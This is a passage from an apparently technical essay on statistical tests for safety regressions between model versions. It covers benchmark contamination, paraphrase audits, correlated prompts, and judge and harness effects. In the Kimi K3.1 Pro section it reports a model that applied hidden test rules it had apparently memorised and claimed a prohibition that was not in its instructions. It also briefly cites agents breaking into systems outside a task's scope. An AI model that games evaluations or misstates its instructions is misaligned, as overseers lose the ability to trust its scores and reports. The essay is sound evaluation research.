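Hasegawa and Small warn that their averaging argument does not extend to rank tests. McNemar's test gives every discordant item the same weight, so it doesn't matter which ones have leaked. In a rank test, a few leaked items can have a large effect if they rank highest, and they may well rank highest. For example, an old version trained on a prompt might score 0 for harm where the new one scores 90. Howard and Pimentel recommend tests that focus on the largest differences, because these can be less sensitive to hidden bias when the real effect is large and rare. If prompts have leaked, such a test might mostly pick out the leaked items.

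### Comparing the changes on reused and fresh items

An evaluator who can afford some fresh items can use them to look for signs of an unequal leak. The evaluator runs both versions on the reused items and on the fresh ones, then calculates

(mean of D on reused items) − (mean of D on fresh items)

If a third of the items in the example above had leaked to the new version, it would be about 5 points worse on the fresh items and no worse on the reused ones, so the comparison would give about −5 points. If they had leaked only to the old version, the result would be positive.

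To test whether the result could be due to chance, the evaluator randomly shuffles which items count as fresh, recalculates the comparison from the paired differences, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of results, including the observed one, that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

The test is exact if the evaluator wrote all the items at the start and chose at random which to hold back. The null hypothesis is then that each item would have had the same D in either group. The random choice makes every arrangement of the group labels equally likely, however difficult the items are and however closely their results are related. If someone writes the fresh items later, the test is at best approximate, because the difference between versions may change on new items for reasons unrelated to a leak.

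With 1,000 reused and 300 fresh items, and a variance of D of about 0.1075 as in the earlier example, the standard error is

√(0.1075/1000 + 0.1075/300) = 0.0216

or about 2.2 percentage points. A gap of 5 points is 2.3 times as large, so a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect it about 64% of the time. The 300 fresh items contribute most of the error. Even with an unlimited number of reused items, the standard error would be 1.9 points.

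A non-significant difference between the two sets does not justify pooling them. If a leak biased the reused items by 2 points, the comparison would detect it only about 15% of the time, yet the combined average would be biased by 1.5 points, which is larger than its standard error of 0.9.

The evaluator also cannot gain precision by subtracting the estimated bias from the result on the reused items. The estimated bias is the reused result minus the fresh result, so subtracting it leaves only the fresh result. The old items add information only if the evaluator has another reason to believe the bias is small. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a rise of about 3.1 points on the fresh items alone. On the reused items alone, it requires 1.7 points plus the largest plausible bias, so the reused items are more sensitive only if that bias is below about 1.4 points. If the old version would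 normally fail 10% of the items, this means that less than 14% of them leaked to it.

### The CleanScore audits

Paraphrases are easier to produce than new items, and they let the evaluator compare two wordings of the same question. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) develops this comparison into a way to audit a model without access to its training data. It uses accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

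For each question, they prepared two rewordings with the same answer and measured how much more often the model answered the original correctly. They write this gap as Δ = τ + β, where τ is the part due to exposure to the original and β is the ordinary effect of rewording, which may make the question slightly harder.

To estimate β, they wrote private questions that no model could have seen and reworded those in the same way. In medical research, a comparison like this, where the true effect must be zero, is a negative control. Rewording may not have quite the same effect on the private questions as on the public ones, so they allow the two effects to differ by up to a stated radius, which plays the same role as Γ. If the public gap lies between L and U, the private gap lies between L′ and U′, and the radius is R, then τ lies between

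L − U′ − R and U − L′ + R

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 200 questions from each benchmark. A model counted as showing an advantage from exposure only if the intervals for both Δ and τ excluded zero, with a radius of 2 points. None of the ten model-benchmark pairs met this condition, and reruns with longer answers and a different scoring method did not change that.

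The limits on τ were wide, however. OLMo-2-7B scored 1.5 points higher on the original GSM8K problems than on the rewordings, and 1.7 points higher on the first wordings of the private problems. The best estimate of τ is therefore about zero, but the published margins of error imply an interval from about −17 to +16 points, mainly because there were only 60 private maths problems. In simulations, the rule detected a 10-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits. The interval for Δ alone detected it in at least 96%, but cannot distinguish exposure from harder wording.

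Opoku and Banahene then created their own leaks by training four small models on the original wording of 100 audited maths problems. They repeated the training with four random seeds and used the other 100 problems for comparison. The table shows how much more accuracy changed on the leaked problems than on the others, in percentage points.

| Model | Leaked wording | Unseen rewordings | Gap a paraphrase audit sees |
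|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +24.3 | +15.4 | +8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +12.5 | +4.0 | +8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +46.0 | +36.1 | +9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | +18.0 | +21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | +25.2 | +19.2 | +6.0 |

On average, about 76% of the gain carried over to wordings the models had never seen, so comparing originals with paraphrases missed that part. The 95% interval runs from 50% to 113%, so an evaluator cannot reliably estimate the full gain by multiplying the gap between originals and paraphrases by four. For StableLM, that gap had the wrong sign.

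The ARC audit missed even more, because it reworded the questions but kept the answer options. A leak that raised one model's accuracy by 49 points on the original questions raised it by 51 points on the reworded ones. When Opoku and Banahene reworded the options too, about 20 points of the gain remained, averaged over four training runs.

The 76% comes from small models and deliberate, concentrated leaks, so it may not apply to a large model whose trillions of words of training text included a few benchmark prompts. The share could be higher for safety prompts, because a model trained to refuse a particular dangerous request will probably also refuse it when it is reworded, but may still answer other dangerous requests.

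### Twenty ways to update a benchmark

Sun, Wang and colleagues tested whether more elaborate changes would help. They used five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, and checked with three detection methods that the models had not already seen the questions. They then trained each model on each benchmark, either for one pass with the benchmark mixed into 20,000 other examples or for three passes on the benchmark alone. They compared the models before and after this training on 20 updated versions of the benchmarks.

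They measured two things. Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the update. Resistance is the share of updated questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result. These are some of the results for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after three passes of training:

| Update | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
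| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translate into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 |
| Combine six kinds of rewording and changes to the options (MPA) | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| Write new questions on recall and basic ideas | 0.655 | 0.965 |

Synonyms hardly helped. The new questions resisted the leak well, but the clean model's results on them often differed from its results on the originals. Of the 16 methods that keep a question's meaning, none was significantly more resistant than the unchanged questions on all five benchmarks, though some worked well in particular cases. Translating RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, into Chinese raised resistance from 0.597 to 0.959.

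Low fidelity is less of a problem in a regression test than in a study that has to preserve old scores, because the evaluator can run both model versions on the updated items. It still matters if the update changes what an item tests. In one example from Sun, Wang and colleagues, adding "in the United States" to a question about the voting age made the original answer wrong. A similar change to a safety prompt could turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

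Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, also show that new questions can reveal leaks that rewordings miss. They reanalysed 74 versions of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained under known conditions. Training on the original test questions increased the score gap between original and reworded questions by an average of 18.7 points compared with the clean model. Training only on the benchmark's official training questions changed the gap by −1.2 points, so ordinary practice did not register as a leak. But when the rewordings themselves had leaked, the gap was −9.1 points, which gave no sign of a problem. Comparing the leaked rewordings with newly written questions revealed a 33.4-point advantage.

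### When the fresh items are harder

Fresh items can also suggest a leak where there is none. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, Xiao and Cheng found that clean models scored about 21 points lower on the rewordings than on the originals. Opoku and Banahene measured how such differences affect a test that shuffles the labels "original" and "reworded" within each question. The test falsely indicated a leak 4% of the time when the wordings were equally hard, 32% when the rewordings lowered the model's score by 5 points, and 69% when they lowered it by 8.8 points.

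The comparison of changes is less vulnerable because it uses two versions. If harder wording lowers both versions' scores by 21 points, the loss cancels in D. Part of the loss remains in D if one version handles unusual wording better, which is more likely after extensive retraining than after a small update.

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote a new set of questions to mirror the misconceptions category of TruthfulQA and ran four tests of whether it could be distinguished from the original. The new set passed all four, and they used it to measure how much the public questions inflated the scores of 20 models. Passing such tests makes a difference in difficulty less likely, but only a random split can make the shuffling test exact.

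A random split also has a weakness if the items are too alike. When Opoku and Banahene trained models on half of a bank of maths problems, the training also affected their performance on the other half. If a leak helps the held-back items as much as the reused ones, the difference between the two changes will be close to zero, even though the new version may be no safer on requests that resemble neither set.

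### Who can set the bound

The counts b and c cannot determine Γ. A result of 44 newly unsafe and 24 newly safe items could come from a regression alone or a leak alone. Hasegawa and Small estimated the bias from a separate survey of drivers, and an evaluator also needs evidence beyond these counts.

The developer is in the best position to supply this bound. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that nobody can certify a benchmark as uncontaminated when it is released, because contamination happens later and is specific to a particular run. It adds that whoever publishes the score is the one able to disclose the contamination. A developer can search each version's training data for the benchmark prompts and report how many it finds. But Xiao and Cheng point out that searches for matching text miss paraphrased copies, so the search gives only a lower bound on the leak. Claiming that a regression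 is real requires an upper bound.

Developers could at least publish b and c. Readers could then calculate the largest Γ at which the result still holds and compare it with their own estimate of the leak.

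## First dispute: are the paired differences symmetric and independent?

The paired tests can give wrong results even on prompts that no model has seen. They assume that a difference of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative, and that differences on separate items are independent. Equal failure rates guarantee this symmetry for pass/fail scores but not for graded ones. Dependence between items affects every test under either kind of scoring.

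### Many small improvements and a few large harms

Suppose harm scores run from 0 to 1, and a new version makes nine responses in ten less harmful by 0.05 and one in ten more harmful by 0.9. The mean difference is

0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.1 × 0.9 = +0.045

so average harm has risen. On 100 items, the sign test counts 90 improvements against 10 worsenings. The Wilcoxon test gives the ten worsenings the highest ranks, 91 to 100, but these add up to only 955 out of a total of 5,050. Coin tosses would give an average of 2,525 with a standard deviation of about 263, so the result is six standard deviations from the average, on the side of improvement. Both tests report a safer model. The sign-flip test on the mean points the other way, with a one-sided p-value for a regression of about 0.06 on 100 items and 0.001 on 400.

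The Wilcoxon test misleads here because, as *Multivariate Symmetry* (2023) explains, it detects whether the sum of two randomly chosen differences is positive more or less than half of the time, rather than testing the mean. In this example, the sum is positive only if at least one difference is a large worsening, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Because this is below half, the test falsely indicates an improvement, and more items would make that result look more certain.

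Skew can also cause false alarms. If nine responses in ten get worse by 0.05 and one in ten improves by 0.45, the mean difference is zero, yet on 100 items the Wilcoxon test reports a regression more than 99% of the time. Supporters of rank tests value them for limiting the influence of extreme scores, which helps when a grader is sometimes erratic, but in safety testing the extreme scores may belong to the most harmful responses.

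### Why the sign-flip test tolerates skew

The sign-flip test is exact when the differences are independent and symmetric, even if their distributions differ, as *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) notes. Without symmetry, the test is no longer exact, but it still works in large samples.

Flipping signs doesn't change the sizes of the differences, so the flipped means average zero and have a variance of (D₁² + … + Dₙ²)/n². With many items, none of which dominates the sum, the central limit theorem makes the distribution of these means close to normal, along with the distribution of the real mean difference over repeated samples of items. If the true mean is zero, the real mean difference has a variance of E[D²]/n, which the variance of the flipped means approaches as n grows. Both distributions therefore approach the same normal distribution, however skewed D is, and the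 false-alarm rate approaches 5%. *Asymptotic symmetry and group invariance for randomization* (2022) proves this for differences drawn independently from one distribution, provided the average of |D|³ is finite, as it always is on a bounded harm scale.

This argument does not apply to the Wilcoxon test. When D is skewed, the expected rank sum can differ from what it would be if signs were assigned by coin toss, even if the mean of D is zero. A larger sample only makes this difference easier to detect.

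The sample size the sign-flip test needs depends on the skew. In the example with many small worsenings and a few large improvements, its false-alarm rate is 12% with 20 items and about 6% with 100. When a few large worsenings balance many small improvements instead, the rate with 20 items is only about 1%, and the greater danger is a missed regression. *Matching Estimators with Few Treated and Many Control Observations* (2019) similarly found, in simulations of a related problem, that the sign-flip test raised too many false alarms only when there were few units and the distribution was very asymmetric.

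### Error rates in simulated search experiments

Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, measured how often the tests give wrong results on realistic graded scores. Their data came from search engines, which researchers compare on a shared set of topics much as developers compare model versions on shared prompts. They fitted statistical models to the scores of pairs of real systems and to the relationship between the two systems' scores on each topic. They then used these models to simulate scores on sets of 25, 50 and 100 new topics, giving both systems in a pair the same distribution of scores so that any significant difference was a false alarm. The simulations produced about 250 million p-values.

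With 50 topics and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the sign-flip test and the t-test, which divides the mean difference by its estimated standard error, both had an actual rate of 5%. A two-sided bootstrap test, which resamples the topics, had a rate of 5.9%. The Wilcoxon and sign tests generally raised too many false alarms and became less reliable as the number of topics grew. Urbano and colleagues recommend that their field stop using these two tests.

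The tests can fail even when both versions have the same distribution of scores. Suppose there are three harm levels, and a third of the prompts go from safe to mildly harmful, a third from mildly to severely harmful, and a third from severely harmful to safe. Each version then has equal shares of the three levels and the mean difference is zero, but D is +1, +1 or −2. On 900 items, there are 600 worsenings and 300 improvements, so the sign test indicates a regression. The Wilcoxon test indicates an improvement, with p ≈ 0.001, because the improvements are larger and get the top ranks.

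An evaluator would lose little by giving up the Wilcoxon test. In a second set of simulations, with real differences between the systems, Urbano and colleagues found that it had about the same power as the sign-flip test, while the sign test had clearly less. The simulations also show that two-sided tests of small changes can give significant results in the wrong direction. With 50 topics and a true difference of 0.01 on one measure, 9.5% of t-tests were significant, and about 7% of those favored the worse system. Harm scores may be more skewed than search scores and contain more zeros, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

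### What to do with the zeros

Most differences on a safety benchmark are zero, often because both versions refuse. The usual Wilcoxon procedure drops these items before ranking the rest. Urbano and colleagues used this procedure and mention Pratt's 1959 alternative, which ranks all the items, including the zeros, and then drops the zeros without re-ranking the rest.

If zeros are dropped before ranking, a slight improvement on one prompt can strengthen the evidence for a regression. Suppose one of thirteen prompts improved by a large amount, eleven got worse by smaller amounts that all differ, and the last did not change. Without the unchanged prompt, the only improvement has rank 12 of 12, and the one-sided p-value for a regression is 70/4,096, or 0.0171. If the last prompt had instead improved very slightly, the improvements would have ranks 1 and 13 of 13, and the p-value would be 109/8,192,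 or 0.0133. Pratt's method gives 0.0120 when the last prompt is unchanged and 0.0133 when it improves slightly, so the improvement weakens the evidence, as it should.

Pratt's method also reduces the influence of the differences' sizes when there are many zeros. If 90 items are unchanged, five get slightly better and five get much worse, the ten changed items have ranks 1 to 10 under the usual procedure and 91 to 100 under Pratt's. The p-value is 0.12 under the usual procedure and 0.38 under Pratt's, because ranks 91 and 100 count almost equally and the test behaves much like a sign test. Neither procedure raises the false-alarm rate if the differences are symmetric, since the signs of the nonzero differences are still fair coin tosses. The sign-flip test on the mean doesn't require choosing between the two procedures, because flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing.

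On pass/fail scores, all the changed items have the same size and share the same average rank. With m = b + c discordant items, that rank is (m + 1)/2, so the positive rank sum is

b × (m + 1)/2

This depends only on b once m is fixed, so on pass/fail data the exact Wilcoxon test gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test. Pratt's method increases every rank by the same amount, so it also gives the same p-value.

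### Harm ratings for eight releases

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, provide a rare set of graded harm scores on prompts used for successive releases. They had 26 professional red teamers, people who try to make models misbehave, write 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only. The other half combined text with an image, and each had a text-only equivalent. They ran the prompts on four models and later on those models' successors. Annotators gave 82,256 harm ratings, from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had written each response.

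The table gives the share of ratings above 1, the share of 5s and the mean, calculated from the published counts.

| Old and new version | Rated harmful at all | Rated extremely harmful | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 5.2% to 1.4% | 1.49 to 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 11% to 19% | 1.8% to 1.5% | 1.21 to 1.33 |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 22.5% to 13.6% | 2.76 to 2.41 |
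| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 12.7% to 8.7% | 2.03 to 1.88 |

The first and last columns agree on the direction of change for three of the families, but not for the GPT models. GPT-5 had more ratings of mild harm and far fewer of extreme harm, and this kind of skew makes the tests give different results. If any harm counts as a failure, the failure rate rises by about 7 points, while the mean rating falls slightly. Using the mean also assumes that a step from 1 to 2 is equal to a step from 4 to 5, and the evaluator needs to make that judgment about harm before seeing the results.

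Ford and colleagues fitted a regression for ordered ratings rather than using a paired test, with a separate baseline for each prompt and each annotator. It estimated that GPT-5 was more harmful than GPT-4o on prompts with images and less harmful on text-only prompts. This method uses the full rating scale and adjusts for strict and lenient annotators, which was important because 17 people rated the first four models and apparently 12 different people rated their successors. But the regression has no term for the individual response. Each response had 12 or more ratings on average, and the regression treats them as separate evidence about the version even though they describe the same answer, so its margins of error are probably too narrow. The appendix also lists comparisons between pairs of models, but the figure for GPT-4o and GPT-5 matches the paper's estimates for refusals rather than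 harm.

A paired analysis could average the ratings for each response and apply the sign-flip test to the differences, keeping each image prompt and its text-only equivalent together. It would still need to correct for the change of annotators.

### Items that change together

Results on variants of one request, such as the ten versions of one jailbreak mentioned earlier, tend to be positively correlated. A test that treats them as independent underestimates how much the mean difference varies by chance.

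For families of m items whose differences have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is larger than the test assumes by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 200 seed requests, five variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 1,000 items carry as much information as 333 independent ones, and the true standard error is √3, or 1.73, times the assumed one. A one-sided 5% test raises an alarm when the mean difference is more than 1.645 assumed standard errors above zero, which is 1.645/1.73 = 0.95 true standard errors. The mean difference exceeds this threshold by chance about 17% of the time. Doubling the number of seed requests does not lower this rate. McNemar's test and the sign-flip test on single items both have this problem, and the Wilcoxon test is affected similarly.

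The table shows the rate for other families. The two cases with a correlation of 0.1 are examples from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The correlations in the last two rows come from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), which measured them on the paired differences between neighbouring leaderboard models, treating the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as families.

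| Items per family | Correlation | Design effect | False alarms at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 12% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 19% |
| 859 | 0.001 (median of nine pairs) | 1.9 | 11% |
| 859 | 0.036 (highest of nine pairs) | 32 | 39% |

Even a tiny correlation matters when families are very large, and the correlation between close variants can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions per underlying rule, and each model's scores on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9. In a comparison of models, treating the questions as separate observations gave a p-value about three times too small. Differences between two models' scores are usually less correlated than one model's scores, because the difficulty a rule poses for both models cancels out.

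Accounting for families sometimes makes no practical difference. *JudgeSense* (2026) recalculated its confidence intervals by resampling source documents instead of items, and none of its conclusions changed, but it had only two to five items per source on average. It also reports a mistake that others could easily make. For two tasks, the analysis script overlooked the field that recorded each item's source, so intervals labelled as allowing for families did not do so.

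The item-level test is still valid for the itemwise null, under which the differences are independent even within a family. But it may reject that null because the new version is worse on a few families and better on others, with no overall change. Such a rejection is evidence that the versions differ, but not that the new one is less safe on average.

### Flipping whole families

The remedy is to swap the version labels on all the items in a family together, which preserves any correlation within the family. The test adds up the differences in each family, flips the signs of these totals at random, and compares the observed mean with the means these flips produce. It requires only that the families are independent of each other and that each family's total is symmetric around zero when nothing has changed.

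*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare models on 136 tasks that involve setting up software to run on servers. The tasks belong to 14 families of 3 to 18 tasks each. Flipping the sign of each family's difference or leaving it alone gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns, few enough for a computer to try them all. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 102 tasks and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 72. Only 24 patterns gave a difference at least that large in either direction, so p = 24/16,384 = 0.0015. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 99 tasks, three fewer than Gemini 3.6 Flash. In that comparison, 9,728 patterns gave a difference at least as large, so p = 0.59.

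With k families, the smallest one-sided p-value this test can produce is 1/2ᵏ, so it needs at least five families to reach significance at the 5% level, however many items each family contains. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports that benchmarks often draw on only two to ten sources. Evaluators writing new prompts will therefore usually learn more from a new seed request than from another variant of an old one.

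If the family totals are skewed, the large-sample argument can still help. With many families, it applies to the mean over families, as it did for items. With a few large families, it can apply within each one, because a family's total may be close to normal if the family contains many items that are not too strongly related. *Randomization Inference* (2024) describes the theory for such cases, in which the flips are approximately valid if the data are close to a symmetric distribution. Each family's total must also be centred on zero, so a version that has become stricter about weapons and laxer about medicines does not meet the condition, even if the two changes cancel. If there are only a few families and they are small and skewed, the argument does not help.

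Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a family. Grouping prompts by seed request is a natural choice, but different seed requests may share a jailbreak template, which makes their families related. For benchmarks without seed or template labels, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by similarity of meaning and fits a statistical model that accounts for the groups. The correction mattered most when the prompts were strongly related and the groups differed greatly in size. Similar meaning does not guarantee that responses change together, so recording where each prompt came from is more reliable.

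### When the scoring treats the versions differently

Exchangeability applies to the recorded scores, so a judge or test program that treats the two versions differently can break it even if the versions are equally safe. The clearest case is a developer who changes the judge's instructions between releases and compares the new score with the old one on file. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same saved responses to 400 harmful requests under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. For DeepSeek V3, one wording gave a harmful-response rate of 15.3%, and another of the same type gave 33.3%. A developer who used the first wording for one release and the second for the next would see an apparent regression of 18 percentage points even if the answers were identical.

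Using the same judge for both versions prevents this error, but the judge may still react differently to each version's style. Across the twelve wordings, the share of responses judged harmful varied by 24.2 points for DeepSeek V3 but only 2.1 for GPT-4.1. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9% harmful against 5.8%) and safer under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was more accurate.

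Even a small bias in the judge can create the appearance of a regression. Suppose both versions fail 10% of 1,000 items, with 30 items newly unsafe and 30 newly safe on average. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of the new version's safe answers as harmful, perhaps because they are longer, the expected counts become about 47 and 29, and McNemar's test would give a false alarm about 60% of the time. Hiding the version names does not prevent this if the judge is reacting to the answers. People could remove many of the false alarms by checking the roughly 77 discordant items by hand. They would also need to check a sample of the items marked safe for both versions, because a judge that is lenient toward the new version may miss some of its failures there.

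The test program, or harness, creates a similar problem. It sets the prompt template, the amount of randomness in the answers, the number of worked examples and the scoring method. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks related to safety and truthfulness, using up to 48 combinations of these settings. On every benchmark, changing the settings reversed the order of at least one pair of models. On XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, each of the six possible rankings occurred under at least one combination. Five of the six still occurred when the setting that made answers most random was excluded.

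Li and colleagues also ran one model through three widely used evaluation programs with nominally identical settings. Its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. These gaps do not measure random error, because the programs scored different things, such as the probability of a full answer or of a single letter. An old score from one program is therefore not a valid baseline for a new score from another. The gap can be much larger for agents, which are models that act through software tools. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI results in which a model's measured tendency to break into systems outside a task's scope fell more than 100-fold in some cases when the model ran with its production harness and instructions.

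Running both versions with one harness removes the mismatch, but the result may still depend on the harness chosen. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared 270 pairs of models twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with two. The winner changed for 16 pairs, 15 of which involved the same small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy on one benchmark was 88.5% without examples and 67.7% with two. A paired test on either set of results could be correct for that harness and still mislead a developer whose users use the model differently.

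Evaluators cannot find these problems by shuffling the version labels and counting false alarms, because shuffling the labels on each item makes the differences symmetric and independent. It removes any skew, family structure or judge bias in the original scores. *Measured or Real?* used this check on its own procedure and found at least one false winner in 5% to 7% of the shuffled benchmarks, which shows that the procedure works about as intended when the labels are exchangeable. A better check is to run one version twice and score the second run as though it were a new release. That would reveal a change in the judge or harness between runs, though not a judge's reaction to a new style of answer.

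## Second dispute: does exposure to the prompts differ between versions?

A leak that reached only one version can hide a regression or create a false one, whereas a leak that reached both equally only weakens the paired test. Defenders of the ordinary test can reply that a new version often starts from the same base model as the old one, so both versions saw the same benchmarks during pre-training, the long first stage in which a base model is made by learning from general text. The next stage, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and developers change it from one version to the next.

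### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the newer model as a post-trained version of the older one. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the newer model had substantially more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of kinds of task. Any difference in exposure therefore probably arose in post-training.

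There is good evidence that Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro differ in their exposure to Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives coding agents realistic tasks and grades their work with hidden tests. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026) audited both models in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*. K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests as though they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while K3 never did. When the auditors edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule.

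*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the audit in November with one attempt per task. An automatic judge looked for hidden rules that neither the task nor any earlier tool output had mentioned. It found them on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for K3. If both models attempted the same tasks, the exact McNemar test applies, and the one-sided p-value is 0.004 if K3's one task was among K3.1 Pro's nine and 0.011 if it was not. The published counts don't show which is the case. K3.1 Pro's rate of 14.3% is lower than the 23.3% in the original audit, but with only 63 tasks, chance could explain the difference.

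Qin and colleagues also asked each model to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro's lists included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3's did on 6. A model asked to do this may make up plausible rules, so K3's six may be lucky guesses, and a more capable model might guess better. On a task asking for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices, which weakens this match as evidence of exposure.

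A case from ordinary task-solving is harder to explain as guessing. In a task about the radioactivity of food, K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to its calculation and had a physical reason to do so. It left the correction out, writing that its instructions prohibited it. The task contains no such prohibition, and the hidden test accepted the uncorrected answer.

A drop in score on altered tasks is a less specific sign of a leak, because the altered tasks may be harder. On 89 programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code, K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell almost as much, from 75.8% to 62.5%. Qin and colleagues didn't run either model's predecessor on the altered tasks, so we can't tell from these drops whether exposure changed between versions.

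### How far base models differ

When a developer replaces the base model between versions, the difference in exposure could be much larger. Qin and colleagues tested four public base models from Baidu (ERNIE), DeepSeek, Tencent (Hy3) and Xiaomi (MiMo) on 20 benchmarks. They showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep generating text after its answer. A base model normally produces more questions in the same format. If one of these matched another item in the test set, they counted that item as leaked.

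A match had to include the whole question, any answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Qin and colleagues ignored capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. ERNIE often reproduced items in the order of the test set. In one output, 14 of the next 15 questions matched completely, and another contained a programming problem from the test set, including its misspelling of "example" as "examble".

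| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
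| The same with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The first five rows give the share of items that each model recited. Marking those items wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. The four models come from four different developers, so the spread shows how much training data can differ, but not how often it differs between successive versions from one developer.

### Why exact matching gives a lower bound

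A model can remember an item well enough to answer it without being able to recite it. It may also have learned from a paraphrase, which the method does not check for. The strict rule, which requires the reference solution to match as well as the question, can miss many leaked questions. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the questions in HumanEval+, but only 6.1% counted as leaked under this rule. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions with more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ. Qin and colleagues warn that a result of zero does not show that the training data were clean.

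The method produced one set of false matches. WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references, consists of paired sentences that differ by a word, so a model shown one sentence can often write the other. The method counted 13% to 14% of the test as recited by each of the four models. These matches account for about a third of the small losses in the averages for DeepSeek and Hy3.

A lower bound on exposure isn't a lower bound on its effect, because a model may have been able to answer some leaked items anyway. The published figures for ERNIE make it possible to compare its accuracy on the items it recited with its accuracy on the rest:

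| Benchmark | Recited items | Accuracy on recited items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 155 of 448 | 76% | 50% |
| GSM8K | about 1,056 of 1,319 | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 427 of 500 | 99% | 97% |

On GPQA, the 50% is close to what the other three models scored on the whole benchmark (48% to 51%). The leak may therefore have added about 9 points to ERNIE's score of 59%, far less than the 26 points lost by marking the recited items wrong. The small differences on GSM8K and OpenBookQA could mean that ERNIE was able to answer the items without the leak, or that it had also seen many of the items it failed to recite.

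### The same leak can affect two versions differently

Old public benchmarks may have leaked into nearly every developer's training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites training leakage and flawed tests as reasons for dropping a set of software tasks published in 2024, and it discusses contamination in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This supports the argument that exposure cancels only if the same items affect both versions about equally.

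Controlled experiments suggest that the effect of exposure depends heavily on the amount. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Rylan Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, while around 100 copies brought them close to the maximum. Two versions could therefore both have trained on the benchmark but gained very different amounts from it.

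Further training on fresh text also weakened the leak's effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems made models with little exposure better at predicting the test solutions, but it made heavily exposed models worse, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 0 to 1 cut the scores of some heavily exposed models by a factor of 40.

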